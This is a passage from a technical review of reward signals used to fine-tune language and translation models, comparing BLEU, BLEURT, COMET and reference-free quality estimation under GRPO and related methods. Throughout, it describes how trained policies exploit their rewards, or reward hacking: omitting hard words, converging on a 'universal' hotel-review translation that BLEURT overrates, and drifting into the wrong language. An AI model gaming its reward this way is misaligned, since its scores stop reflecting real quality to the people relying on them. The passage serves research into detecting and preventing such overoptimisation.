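| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developers' own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random reward is a control, like the constant reward that Choshen and colleagues used. A constant reward wouldn't work as a control in GRPO because it makes every advantage zero. Chang and colleagues included the random reward because other researchers had found that random rewards improved Qwen models at mathematics. On chat prompts, it raised the 7B model's score by only 1.0 point and lowered the 3B model's by 4.3. The 7B model's 10.3-point gain with BLEU therefore came from the information in the reward.

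The control doesn't show which information in BLEU produces the gain. BLEU rewards the right length, format and content, and a much simpler reward, such as closeness to the reference's length, might achieve part of the gain. The starting models had no chat training from their developers, apart from what Qwen may have seen in its general data. In one example, the untrained Qwen model answered a request for headlines with an unrelated programming exercise that contained a stray piece of Korean. Even an imprecise reward can distinguish such an answer from a relevant one.

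BLEU's results also depended on the choice of prompts. In runs with 1,000 prompts on the 7B model, the average score was 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones, 38.8 with medium ones and 33.4 with the easiest, which was slightly below the untrained model's score. On easy prompts the answers already resemble the reference, so differences in BLEU are probably mostly noise, which GRPO amplifies. The reward model was less sensitive to prompt choice. When Chang and colleagues used it to select the 5,000 hardest prompts for its own training runs, its results for the two Qwen models changed by less than a point, though Llama's dropped to 27.8.

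To find the 5,000 hard prompts to train on, the developer needs references for all 50,000.

### Testing the claim of parity

Chang and colleagues describe BLEU as competitive with the reward model, and the benchmarks support this for the 7B model. The reward model's overall lead of 1.3 points comes entirely from MT-Bench, where it led 76.8 to 70.8. MT-Bench is the smallest of the four benchmarks, with 80 questions. BLEU was ahead by an average of 0.2 points on the other three. With only the 1,000 hardest prompts, BLEU led overall, 45.3 to 44.1.

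The claim is weaker for the 3B model, where the reward model beat BLEU on all four benchmarks, by an average of 2.4 points. For Llama, BLEU was slightly ahead of the reward model, but a single supervised pass beat both.

Supervised training is the harder comparison for BLEU. One pass over 5,000 references takes about 156 steps at the same batch size, so the one-pass result gives supervised training far fewer updates than GRPO. With 1,250 steps, supervised training beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.9 points on the 3B model, and matched it on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between methods this different is strictly fair. Equal steps also don't mean equal computing time, because GRPO has to generate eight answers per prompt. On benchmark scores alone, a developer with good references would have little reason to prefer GRPO with BLEU to supervised training.

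BLEU did have one stylistic advantage over supervised training. The 7B model trained on BLEU repeated itself less and wrote shorter answers, averaging 686 tokens compared with 947 after one supervised pass. Chang and colleagues don't give these figures for the longer supervised runs.

A language model judging a benchmark could miss faults that people would notice, so Chang and colleagues also had two people compare the 7B models trained on BLEU and on the reward model. The annotators saw 120 pairs of answers, 30 from each benchmark, in random order and without labels. One annotator found the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

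This measure counts ties as successes, so a model can score above 50% while losing more comparisons than it wins. For example, a model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45% would score 55%. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer outright in 57 of the 120 pairs. If that annotator marked more than six ties, the reward model won more pairs than BLEU did. At least one annotator marked a tie in 57 pairs. In the other 63, both chose a winner, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.34, where 1 would be complete agreement.

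The annotators were two of the paper's co-authors, although they had not set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand. An evaluation of this size can rule out a collapse in quality, like the one raters saw in summaries from models trained on ROUGE, but it can't show that the two models are equally good. The evaluation also didn't include the supervised model.

### Factual accuracy

BLEU's best result against the reward model was on factual accuracy. Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, a program that extracts checkable claims from an answer and looks for support in web search results. Its precision is the share of claims with support. Its recall compares the number of supported claims with a target K for each dataset and can't exceed 1. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. These are the results for the 7B models, with supervised training limited to one pass in the main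 comparison:

| Questions | Measure | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (200) | F1 | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| FreshQA (200) | Precision | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| LongFact (100) | F1 | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| LongFact (100) | Precision | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| AskHistorians (100) | F1 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |
| AskHistorians (100) | Precision | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |

The model trained with BLEU had the highest precision on all three sets. A plausible reason is that a correct name or number matches the reference, while a reward model has to assess a claim's truth using what it learned in training. On FreshQA, the model trained with the reward model offset its lower precision by writing longer answers with more claims.

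The differences in F1 are small, and VeriScore makes mistakes. In one answer about the world's oldest living person, it accepted the claim that she "lived through the Great Depression" but rejected the claim that she "has lived through the Great Depression". It also doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question. The result suggests that training on BLEU doesn't harm accuracy, and may improve it, but a comparison with human fact-checkers would be stronger evidence.

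### What changed after 2016

Chang and colleagues credit BLEU's better results to stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms, but their experiments isolate only the effect of the references. The runs with Gemini's long references showed that an unsuitable source of references can remove almost the whole gain.

The evidence on how the base model affects gains is indirect. Training with BLEU as the reward raised the 7B Qwen model's score by 10.3 points, the 3B model's by 3.7 and Llama's by 3.1. This fits the idea that a stronger model gains more, but Llama also came from a different family and had already had supervised training on the same pool. None of these studies trained an older, weaker network on the new prompts and references.

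Google and Shen et al. had already compared many samples per sentence, so group sampling is not new. Chang et al. did not test GRPO against REINFORCE or minimum risk training. The best evidence that comparing samples helps is Kiegeland and Kreutzer's result on new data, which they measured in BLEU.

How much a model has left to learn may explain more than any of these. Google's network had already trained to convergence on the reference translations, so training on BLEU added little, as with the familiar talks in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments. The Qwen models had not yet trained on the chat references. When Chang and colleagues added a supervised stage before GRPO, the final results were worse. The tasks also differ. A chat model can improve by adopting the right format and including the requested facts, which n-grams capture well, while a good translation system mostly needs to fix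 single words and phrases.

### How a policy can exploit BLEU

One weakness of BLEU is that its formula penalizes a wrong word about as much as a missing one. In the German example, a policy that is uncertain about the verb could omit it and write "the committee the proposal on Monday", which scores 0.599 with the same smoothing as before. A wrong guess, "approved", scores 0.592, and a correct guess, which matches the reference, scores 1. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than omitting the verb whenever the guess has more than about a 2% chance of being right. The same calculation applies to dates, names and figures in a chat answer, where a wrong guess can mislead the reader and an omission usually doesn't.

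The broken sentence without a verb also scores slightly higher than the good translation with "plan" instead of "proposal". A policy that doesn't know the reference's wording can raise its score by keeping to common phrases and leaving out whatever is hard to predict. It can also learn the typical length of the references, because the brevity penalty lowers the score of short answers even when they are complete. In a medical example from *Med-U1* (2025), the reference was a full sentence stating that the ratio of a baby's weight to the placenta's is about 6:1. The model answered only "6:01", which the researchers considered accurate, but its BLEU score was 0.01. They replaced BLEU with a mixture of exact matching and ROUGE-L.

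With one reference, a policy can get a BLEU score of at most 1, by copying the reference. Padding lowers precision, clipping prevents any gain from repetition, and the brevity penalty brings the score of very short outputs close to zero. If the reference is good, a policy that pushes BLEU close to its maximum must therefore write good text. ROUGE-2 recall lacks this property, since an output that contains the whole reference followed by any amount of nonsense still scores 1. A learned score doesn't guarantee good text either, because its highest-scoring text may be one that no rater ever saw.

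A fixed reference limits how far a policy can exploit BLEU, but the limit is loose at the scores that policies reach. Google's best English–French system had a BLEU of 41 out of 100, and many different texts can score 41, including some with reversed meanings or missing verbs. A gain in BLEU therefore isn't necessarily a gain in quality.

Chang and colleagues looked for signs of exploitation in their trained models. The clearest oddity was the opening "Certainly!" in 27% of the 7B model's answers and 52% of the 3B model's. BLEU is an unlikely cause, since the word occurs in fewer than 1% of the references. The models trained on the reward model similarly began 35% and 71% of their answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified slight tendencies that the Qwen models already had. Such amplification would resemble the peakiness effect that Choshen and colleagues described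 in translation.

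## Training on learned metrics that read a reference

Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET use a reference, as BLEU does, but a neural network determines how much the reference affects the score, and some text can score highly whatever the reference is. Two studies used BLEURT as a reward, with very different results. In the 2021 study, people found the translations about as good after this training as before it, or slightly better. In the 2023 study, one policy produced one of two nearly identical German passages praising a hotel for more than a third of its English test sentences.

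### BLEURT and BLEU with the same training rule

Shu and colleagues trained networks to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. They then fine-tuned each network twice with their contrastive-margin loss, once with smoothed BLEU as the reward and once with BLEURT. The two runs otherwise differed only in the size of the margin.

| Source language | Measure | Before | After BLEU training | After BLEURT training |
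|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | BLEU | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 |
| German | BLEURT | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | BLEU | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 |
| Romanian | BLEURT | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | BLEU | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 |
| Russian | BLEURT | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | BLEU | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 |
| Japanese | BLEURT | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by between 11% and 80%. These percentages exaggerate the change, because zero has no special meaning on BLEURT's scale. The largest gain, 0.069 for Russian, is about a seventh of the standard deviation of scores among ordinary translations. Training on BLEU raised BLEU by less than a point in every language pair. It was also less stable, which Shu and colleagues attribute to BLEU often giving near-identical outputs the same score.

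With BLEURT as the reward, BLEU fell in three of the four pairs. To find out whether quality had fallen too, Shu and colleagues hired crowd workers to compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese. There were 50 comparisons per language for each pair of models, with three workers voting on each. The workers judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether any meaning is missing). This table combines the three languages and gives the percentage of wins and losses for the first model named, with ties making up the rest:

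| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against starting model | 24–22 | 21–21 | 23–17 |
| BLEU-trained against starting model | 26–16 | 21–17 | 22–16 |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27–23 | 23–23 | 25–22 |

Shu and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that BLEURT training improves adequacy and coverage. They had at most 150 comparisons, so the lead of 23% to 17% in coverage is about 35 wins to 26 losses, which could easily be chance. In adequacy, the BLEU-trained model beat the starting model by more than the BLEURT-trained model did. The workers mostly compared translations with the reference, since few of them were likely to know the source language.

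The evaluation shows that BLEU can fall sharply without a large drop in quality. For Japanese, BLEU fell by 8 points, but the workers judged the BLEURT-trained model's output more adequate in 26% of comparisons and the starting model's in 29%.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 outputs, ten per language, for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. They judged 25 translations better than before, 10 similar and 5 worse. Of the 25, 16 had more accurate wording, 6 had better word order and 3 had better coverage. In one example, the reference has "recent" scientific achievements, and the translation changed from "modern" to "the latest" breakthroughs. Because they picked only outputs that BLEURT had scored much higher, the sample is weak evidence about the average translation, but it does show that BLEURT was often right when it disagreed with BLEU.

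Training on a learned reward can raise BLEU as well as lower it. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) trained a network to translate English into German and French. They used PPO, which is related to GRPO but estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group mean. With training data filtered for quality, COMET training raised BLEU from 35.45 to 35.90 on one language pair and from 35.62 to 36.62 on the other. BLEU training raised it slightly less, to 35.55 and 36.26. The choice of data affected BLEU more than the choice of reward. COMET training ended at 35.05 and 35.50 with unfiltered data, and at 33.60 and 25.08 with a poorly chosen filter.

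### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training with six different metrics as rewards. They translated between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, and examined each policy at the point where its reward was highest. These are the changes from the starting model when the reward was BLEURT:

| Direction | Steps to highest BLEURT | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
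|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% |
| English–Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% |
| English–Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| German–English | 100 | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese–English | 550 | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish–English | 250 | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

COMET scores can be negative, so a fall of more than 100% means the average went from positive to negative. Training on BLEURT did little harm for translation into English and usually raised the other learned metrics, but it destroyed the policy for translation into German and Chinese.

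The policy produced the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 sentences in the English–German test set. The text praises a hotel's location and staff and contains the nonsense word "hilfehilfsbereit". For another 386 sentences, the policy produced a version that differed by one capital letter and a dash. Yan and colleagues call such an output a universal translation because it scores well against almost any reference. BLEURT gave the hotel text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine.

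BARTScore failed more often. It is not trained on human ratings and scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, given another text. When BARTScore was the reward, BLEU fell by at least 98% in five of the six translation directions. Yan and colleagues computed BARTScore from the source alone for translation out of English. They used the reference for translation into English, but the German–English and Chinese–English policies still collapsed. The German–English policy's two most frequent outputs were "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

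Training on the other metrics did not cause a collapse. With COMET as the reward, COMET rose by between 1.5% and 16.5% and BLEU fell by between 2.6% and 14.8%, depending on the translation direction. Training on UniTE lowered BLEU by up to 39%. Training on either COMET or UniTE mostly raised the other's score, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that these metrics may be more robust. But both use the same pretrained encoder, so they may share faults. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a fault that all the metrics share, because they detect faults by looking for drops in the other metrics' scores.

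They trace the hotel text to the translation network's training data, which contains many hotel reviews. The network could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT's high scores made them more frequent. They suggest that BLEURT overrates these sentences because its own training data came partly from the same corpora, but they did not test this by removing the reviews or retraining BLEURT. They suspect that BARTScore's problem comes from the method itself, since a score based on probability favours text that is easy to generate.

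Yan and colleagues tried two remedies, both on English–German. The first adds next-word training on the references:

L = λ · L(minimum risk) + (1 − λ) · L(next word).

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared, BLEU stayed steady and the learned metrics rose. The reference is then both an input to BLEURT and a text to which the policy must keep assigning high probability. The hotel text can score well on BLEURT, but a policy that writes it for every source will have a high next-word loss on the references.

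The second remedy averages BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. To check for repeated outputs, Yan and colleagues measured entropy, which is 11.55 bits for 3,003 sentences if no two are the same. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 different sentences used equally often, while both combinations gave 11.55. The combination with COMET raised the COMET score by about 14.5%, little more than the 13.4% from training on COMET alone. Yan and colleagues did not run a human evaluation of either remedy, so the results show that the collapse stopped, but not that the translations improved.

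### Why BLEURT collapsed in one study and not in the other

Shu and colleagues trained only on translation into English, where training on BLEURT did not collapse in Yan and colleagues' experiments either. The two groups' German–English runs were especially similar. Both used the same type of network and data from WMT 2014, and their starting models scored 30.2 and 31.4 BLEU. Training on BLEURT then lowered BLEU by 4% in Shu and colleagues' study and by 1% in Yan and colleagues'. Differences between the starting models therefore explain little of the difference between the studies' results.

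The direction of translation is the best-tested explanation. Yan and colleagues kept the metric, the loss and the type of network the same, and training on BLEURT failed only for translation out of English, but they don't establish why. The hotel reviews can't be the whole reason, because the German–English policy learned from the same reviews and did not collapse. BLEURT may have learned to judge English better than German or Chinese, but nobody has tested this.

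Training length also matters, at least for English–German. Early in that run, before the collapse, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE all improved, although BLEU and BERTScore fell. A developer who stopped there and checked only learned metrics would have reported a success. The effect of length is harder to separate from that of translation direction when comparing runs. The German–English run peaked after 100 steps and the English–German run after 5,750, but the English–German run continued because the policy had found a way to keep raising BLEURT. Shu and colleagues also chose the point where BLEURT was highest on validation data, and this more cautious stopping rule didn't protect them. Step counts in the two studies aren't directly comparable because the batches and optimisers differed.

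Neither study tested whether the BLEURT version or the loss explains the difference in their results. Shu and colleagues used BLEURT-Base, while Yan and colleagues used the later BLEURT-20. The contrastive-margin loss stops changing the model once the best output is far enough ahead of the worst. Minimum risk training has no such limit, so the margin may have slowed any drift. But minimum risk training with BLEURT-20 was stable for translation into English, so that combination isn't enough to cause a collapse. Training an English–German policy with each combination of loss and BLEURT version would show whether either factor explains the difference.

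### Rewards for individual words

All the rewards so far give a whole translation one number, so an update can't single out the wrong word. Some newer metrics also mark where the errors are. xCOMET, for example, labels spans of the output as minor, major or critical errors, with or without a reference.

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, converted these labels into a reward for each token. In their scheme, a token in a correct passage gets 8, in a minor error 4, in a major error 2 and in a critical error 1. If the policy writes "the committee approved the proposal on Monday" and xCOMET marks only "approved", as a major error, the seven words get 8, 8, 2, 8, 8, 8 and 8. The policy and xCOMET may split words differently, so every piece of a word receives the same reward. The simplest update then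 sums over the tokens,

Σₜ rₜ ∇log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where rₜ is the reward of token t. In the main experiments, Ramos and colleagues used a version of PPO that computes an advantage for each token.

On WMT's 2018 English–German test, training a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model with xCOMET's token-level reward raised its COMET-22 score from 87.18 to 88.27, while training with xCOMET's sentence-level score left it at 87.18. With a larger language model on the 2024 test, COMET-22 rose from 72.18 to 72.73 with the sentence-level reward and to 74.66 with the token-level one. Token-level BLEU brought almost no gain over sentence-level BLEU, which suggests that token-level rewards help only if the metric can locate errors.

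The severity values mattered as much as the level of detail. Ramos and colleagues tested five sets of these values on English–French. The supervised network scored 86.01 on COMET-22, and training with a sentence-level reward computed from the same error labels gave 86.08.

| Severity values | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
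| Usual MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Own values, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Correct or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

Only one set of values improved on the supervised network. With the usual MQM weights, the token-level reward did slightly worse than the sentence-level one. Ramos and colleagues attribute the result to the gradual steps between their own values, but the reversed version also has gradual steps and did no better than the MQM weights. A developer who adopts token-level rewards will probably need to tune these values.

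The values also affect length. If every correct word adds 8 to the reward, a longer translation can get a larger total. Under the MQM weights, a correct word adds nothing, and an empty translation loses no points because it contains no errors. Ramos and colleagues say that PPO's clipping reduces the advantage of long outputs. Omissions are also hard to penalize, because a missing word has no token to receive the penalty.

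On English–French, the token-level reward raised BLEU from 45.63 to 46.58 but lowered the character-overlap score chrF from 67.59 to 60.07. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training emphasized tokens over characters. However, chrF was near 60 with all five sets of severity values, including those that barely changed BLEU, so the cause may be something else common to these runs, such as output formatting.

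Two professional translators rated 200 of the English–German translations from the 2018 test on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaged over both raters, supervised training scored 59.4, the token-level reward 61.5, the sentence-level reward 62.2 and the human reference 68.0. Both rewards seem to have improved the translations, but the token-level reward scored higher than the sentence-level reward only on COMET-22, not with the raters. On the 2024 test, which has longer passages, the token-level reward averaged 82.6, or 2.3 points more than the sentence-level reward, and its lead was larger on longer texts. This fits the reason for using token-level rewards, which is that one score for a long passage gives little information about which words were wrong.

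Google has since used the idea in a released system. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by the Google Translate Research Team, describes adding token-level advantages to those computed from sentence-level scores, and credits Ramos and colleagues. The system's error-marking model doesn't use references, and chrF is the only translation reward that does.

### What the reference still constrains

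A reference gives the network information it would otherwise have to infer from the source, such as the right verb, name or date, and also shows it the target language. BLEURT doesn't read the source, so a copied source sentence can't score higher for resembling it. COMET reads both the source and the reference through a multilingual encoder, where a sentence and its translation may have similar vectors, so it probably protects against copying less than BLEU does.

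Whether the network uses this information depends on the fault. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied wrong numbers and names. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence, treated the samples as references, and used a metric to choose the translation most similar to them on average. In one example, COMET chose a translation in which a musician left his band in 1980, though the year in the source was 1970. Across German–English and English–German, 4.4% of numbers were wrong when BLEU chose the translation, 7.2% with a version of COMET trained on DA ratings, and 16.6% with one trained on MQM.

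COMET usually scores a correct translation higher than an otherwise identical one with a wrong number, as an earlier WMT test had found. But it gives the number too little weight when the candidates differ in many ways at once, as samples in a training group do. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with additional artificial examples, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. They studied how to choose among finished translations, not training, but best-of-k fine-tuning would train the policy on translations chosen in much the same way.

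A trained system can get worse at translating names even when it improves overall. In Google's human evaluation, the largest TranslateGemma model made fewer or less serious errors than its starting model in seven of ten language pairs. For Japanese–English, however, its MQM error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4, which *TranslateGemma Technical Report* attributes to mistranslated names. The model also had a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, so the rewards may not be the cause.

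Using a reference also doesn't reliably prevent the policy from adding text. When Yan and colleagues changed BARTScore to measure only how well the output predicts the reference, the policy learned a suffix that it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score. ROUGE-2 recall has the same weakness, which is obvious from its formula, but a learned metric's weaknesses may become apparent only after a policy has exploited them.

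A simple check during training is to score some of the policy's outputs against references for other sentences. A good translation should then lose most of its score, as ordinary translations did when Gain and colleagues gave COMET the wrong references. The hotel text would keep its high score. The check wouldn't catch a wrong number or name in an otherwise good translation.

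## Training on quality estimation without references

A QE model needs only a source text and an output, so a developer can train a policy on any text in the source language, even if nobody has translated it. The policy also has no reference to imitate, so a translation that is better than a human's can earn a higher reward. This matters most for strong policies because, as Kim and colleagues argue, human references are no longer the best translations.

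The drawback is that the score depends entirely on the network, with no reference to check the output against. If the output contains a wrong date, the network has to detect the mismatch with the source by itself.

In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) train the policy without references, but they point out that the networks that compute their reward had already been trained on large collections of translated text. The reward may be unreliable for a language missing from those collections.

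### Three QE models and two policies

He and colleagues tested three QE models as rewards: COMET-QE-DA, COMET-QE-MQM and UniTE-MUP, a version of UniTE that they gave only the source and the output. They trained two policies, the general language model LLaMA-2-7B and the translation model NLLB-200-1.3B. Each policy learned four translation directions at once, from either a high-resource set (English–German and English–Chinese, in both directions) or a low-resource set (English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech, in both directions). The three rewards, two policies and two language sets give 12 combinations.

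Both policies were first trained with supervision on 2 million translated pairs for the high-resource set and 200,000 for the low-resource set. They were then fine-tuned using best-of-8, with 1,024 source sentences per round, for 10 rounds with LLaMA and 20 with NLLB.

The table shows how much BLEURT, multiplied by 100, changed from its value after supervised training. The first number in each cell is for plain best-of-8, and the second is for best-of-8 with a rule that rejects certain outputs.

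| Policy | Languages | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | high-resource | +2.1 / +2.7 | +2.9 / +3.3 | +1.8 / +2.5 |
| LLaMA | low-resource | +11.0 / +10.9 | +2.9 / +6.2 | +10.0 / +10.4 |
| NLLB | high-resource | +0.5 / +1.9 | +7.7 / +8.2 | −0.2 / −0.7 |
| NLLB | low-resource | −18.0 / +6.6 | −7.5 / +6.2 | −20.0 / +6.4 |

The −20.0 is calculated from the paper's averages, although the paper prints −19.2. Without the rule, BLEURT rose in eight of the 12 combinations. The problem is worse than these results show, because He and colleagues picked the best checkpoint (a saved state of the policy) on development data. With COMET-QE-DA, three of the four combinations had a stage of training in which the reward rose while BLEURT fell. In two of these, BLEURT improved at first, so an earlier checkpoint was still good, but in the third it fell from the start.

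NLLB on the low-resource languages did badly with all three QE models. With COMET-QE-DA, the average COMET score rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18.0. The results for each direction show where the disagreement comes from:

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
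| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |

English–Ukrainian improved on every metric, but the other three directions collapsed on BLEURT and chrF. He and colleagues read the outputs and found many in the wrong language. COMET scores fell only slightly for two of the collapsed directions and rose by 16.5 points for the third, Czech–Ukrainian.

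COMET shares COMET-QE's weakness for translations in the wrong language, even though it had a correct reference for each sentence. He and colleagues conjecture that this is because the two models are so similar. The explanation is plausible, since both use a multilingual encoder that may give a sentence similar vectors in different languages. BLEURT, which doesn't read the source, lowered its scores sharply for these translations. He and colleagues did not test the conjecture directly, and the overlap in COMET and COMET-QE's training data is another possible cause.

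### How a rare error takes over

The whisky heading shows how such errors start. COMET-QE-DA scored the correct translation 2.84, one with invented rules 5.60 and one in German 4.58. If a policy sampled all three, best-of-k fine-tuning would train it on the one with invented rules. GRPO would assign them advantages of −1.32, +1.11 and +0.21, in that order, so it would make both wrong translations more likely and the correct one less likely.

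He et al. tracked how often the policy wrote translations of abnormal length or in the wrong language. Both errors were uncommon until late in training, then surged. Repeated selection can explain the delay. In the earlier example, a fault starts in one output in 1,000, always scores highest, and spreads because the policy copies it exactly. With eight candidates per source instead of 32, the share of faulty outputs would be 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. A developer who sampled outputs after the second round would find about 94% of them normal, and the reward would be rising.

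### Rejecting outputs by length and language

He and colleagues sorted the most common faults into two groups. Length errors include invented additions, omissions and repeated text, and language errors include copies of the source. Their remedy changes the reward to

r⁺(x, y) = −∞ if |y|/|x| is outside [L, U] or y is in the wrong language,

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) otherwise.

Here |x| and |y| are the lengths of the source and the output in tokens, and a language-detection program identifies the output's language. For each language pair, the interval [L, U] covers the most frequent 50% of length ratios in the supervised training data, so about half of those training translations would fail the length test. Best-of-8 can work with such a strict rule because it needs only one acceptable candidate per source. The rule presumably pushes the policy towards translations of typical length, even when a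 longer or shorter translation would be better.

A reward of −∞ works only when the algorithm uses the reward to select outputs. Minimum risk training and GRPO average the rewards in a group, so they need a finite penalty. He et al. tried a penalty of 1 with minimum risk training but couldn't get the training to converge stably.

In the worst case with COMET-QE-DA, BLEURT rose by 6.6 points with the rule instead of falling by 18.0, and COMET rose by 8.1 points. The rule improved results in ten of the 12 combinations and made them slightly worse in the other two. One of those two was NLLB with UniTE-MUP on the high-resource languages, where BLEURT fell with or without the rule. He et al. suspect that this policy exploited errors unrelated to length or language.

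The experiments don't separate the rule's contribution from the QE model's. After supervised training, NLLB had a chrF of only 15.2 for Chinese–English, while LLaMA had 46.3. NLLB may often have been writing in the wrong language by then, so a language check alone could have improved it. A useful control would pick at random among the outputs that pass the rule. If training on those outputs helped as much, the QE model's scores would have added nothing.

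In the German example, the rule rejects the copied source (D) but accepts the reversed translation (B), because B is in English and has a normal length. If the policy sampled only these two, best-of-k with the invented QE scores would train on D without the rule and on B with it. The rule can't detect a wrong meaning. He and colleagues say that it can't detect hallucinations (content with no basis in the source) either, and that they have not completely solved overoptimisation. They add that language detectors are unreliable for languages with very little data, which are among the ones where training without references would be most useful.

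Professional translators compared LLaMA's translations from before and after training with the rule. They judged the new translation better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English, which is good evidence that training did no general harm. The size of the improvement is less certain because these percentages include ties. For English–Chinese, BLEURT barely changed, from 69.3 to between 69.0 and 70.0 depending on the QE model, so many of the 92.5% may be ties. The translators did not rate the low-resource languages, where the collapses happened.

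These results don't show that a policy can surpass human translators, because the translators compared its output only with that of an earlier version. The trained policies also still trailed the best systems at WMT 2022. On the low-resource languages, the best policy averaged a BLEURT of 69.6, compared with 79.1 for the competition winners.

### How much text the policy needs

LLaMA's ten rounds used about 10,000 source sentences. For comparison, He and colleagues continued supervised training on up to 3 million more translated pairs in the low-resource languages, after removing pairs with length or language errors. The extra pairs did not consistently improve results, and the policy trained on the QE reward did much better.

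The 3 million pairs came from WikiMatrix, a collection of sentences matched automatically across Wikipedia's language editions, and He and colleagues suggest that the pairs were low quality. The policy also received information from the human ratings used to train the QE model, which the count of source sentences leaves out. For both reasons, the comparison doesn't show that a source sentence is worth 300 translated ones. A few thousand professional translations might have been a stronger baseline.

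He and colleagues think the supervised policy could already translate better than it usually did, and that reward training brought this ability out. The policy trained only on its own translations, so it had to be able to write the good ones already. Two other results support this view. Larger versions of NLLB gained more from the same training, and a 600-million-parameter network that had supervised training on 80 million pairs but no pretraining gained nothing.

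Garcia-Estrada and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised training more evenly, using each to train NLLB models to translate from English into 13 languages. The GRPO reward was the average of CometKiwi's score and a similarity score from LaBSE, a network that encodes sentences from many languages as vectors. Both methods used the same 997 English sentences, and supervised training also used their human translations. The researchers measured the results with chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words. Averaged over the 13 languages, the 600-million-parameter model gained 1.7 points from GRPO, 1.1 from one pass of supervised training and 2.1 from three passes. Supervised training was at least as effective when good translations were available, and GRPO had to generate and score 12 translations per sentence.

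Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested how much text the two methods needed in Basque and Traditional Chinese. In both languages, each method needed about 500 sentences to produce statistically significant gains. Training on 10,000 sentences of English news mostly gave similar gains on the same test set to training on the 997 sentences, although the news was also less like the test material.

The Japanese results suggest that a policy may improve in ways that its references don't capture. Three passes of supervised training raised chrF++ by 1.5 points and COMET-22 by 0.006, while GRPO raised them by 0.9 points and 0.018. However, COMET-22 is closely related to CometKiwi, the reward, so it may simply give high scores to the same kinds of translation. BERTScore was also higher with GRPO, by a smaller margin.

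One bilingual annotator per language compared 50 pairs of translations from before and after GRPO. For Traditional Chinese, the annotator preferred the new translation in 68% of pairs and the old one in 8%. The starting model was known to mix Traditional and Simplified characters, so much of this gain may come from writing in the right script. The annotators for Turkish, Polish and Bengali had no significant preference, though the Bengali annotator preferred the old translation more often, 31% to 20%, even though chrF++ had risen by 2 points.

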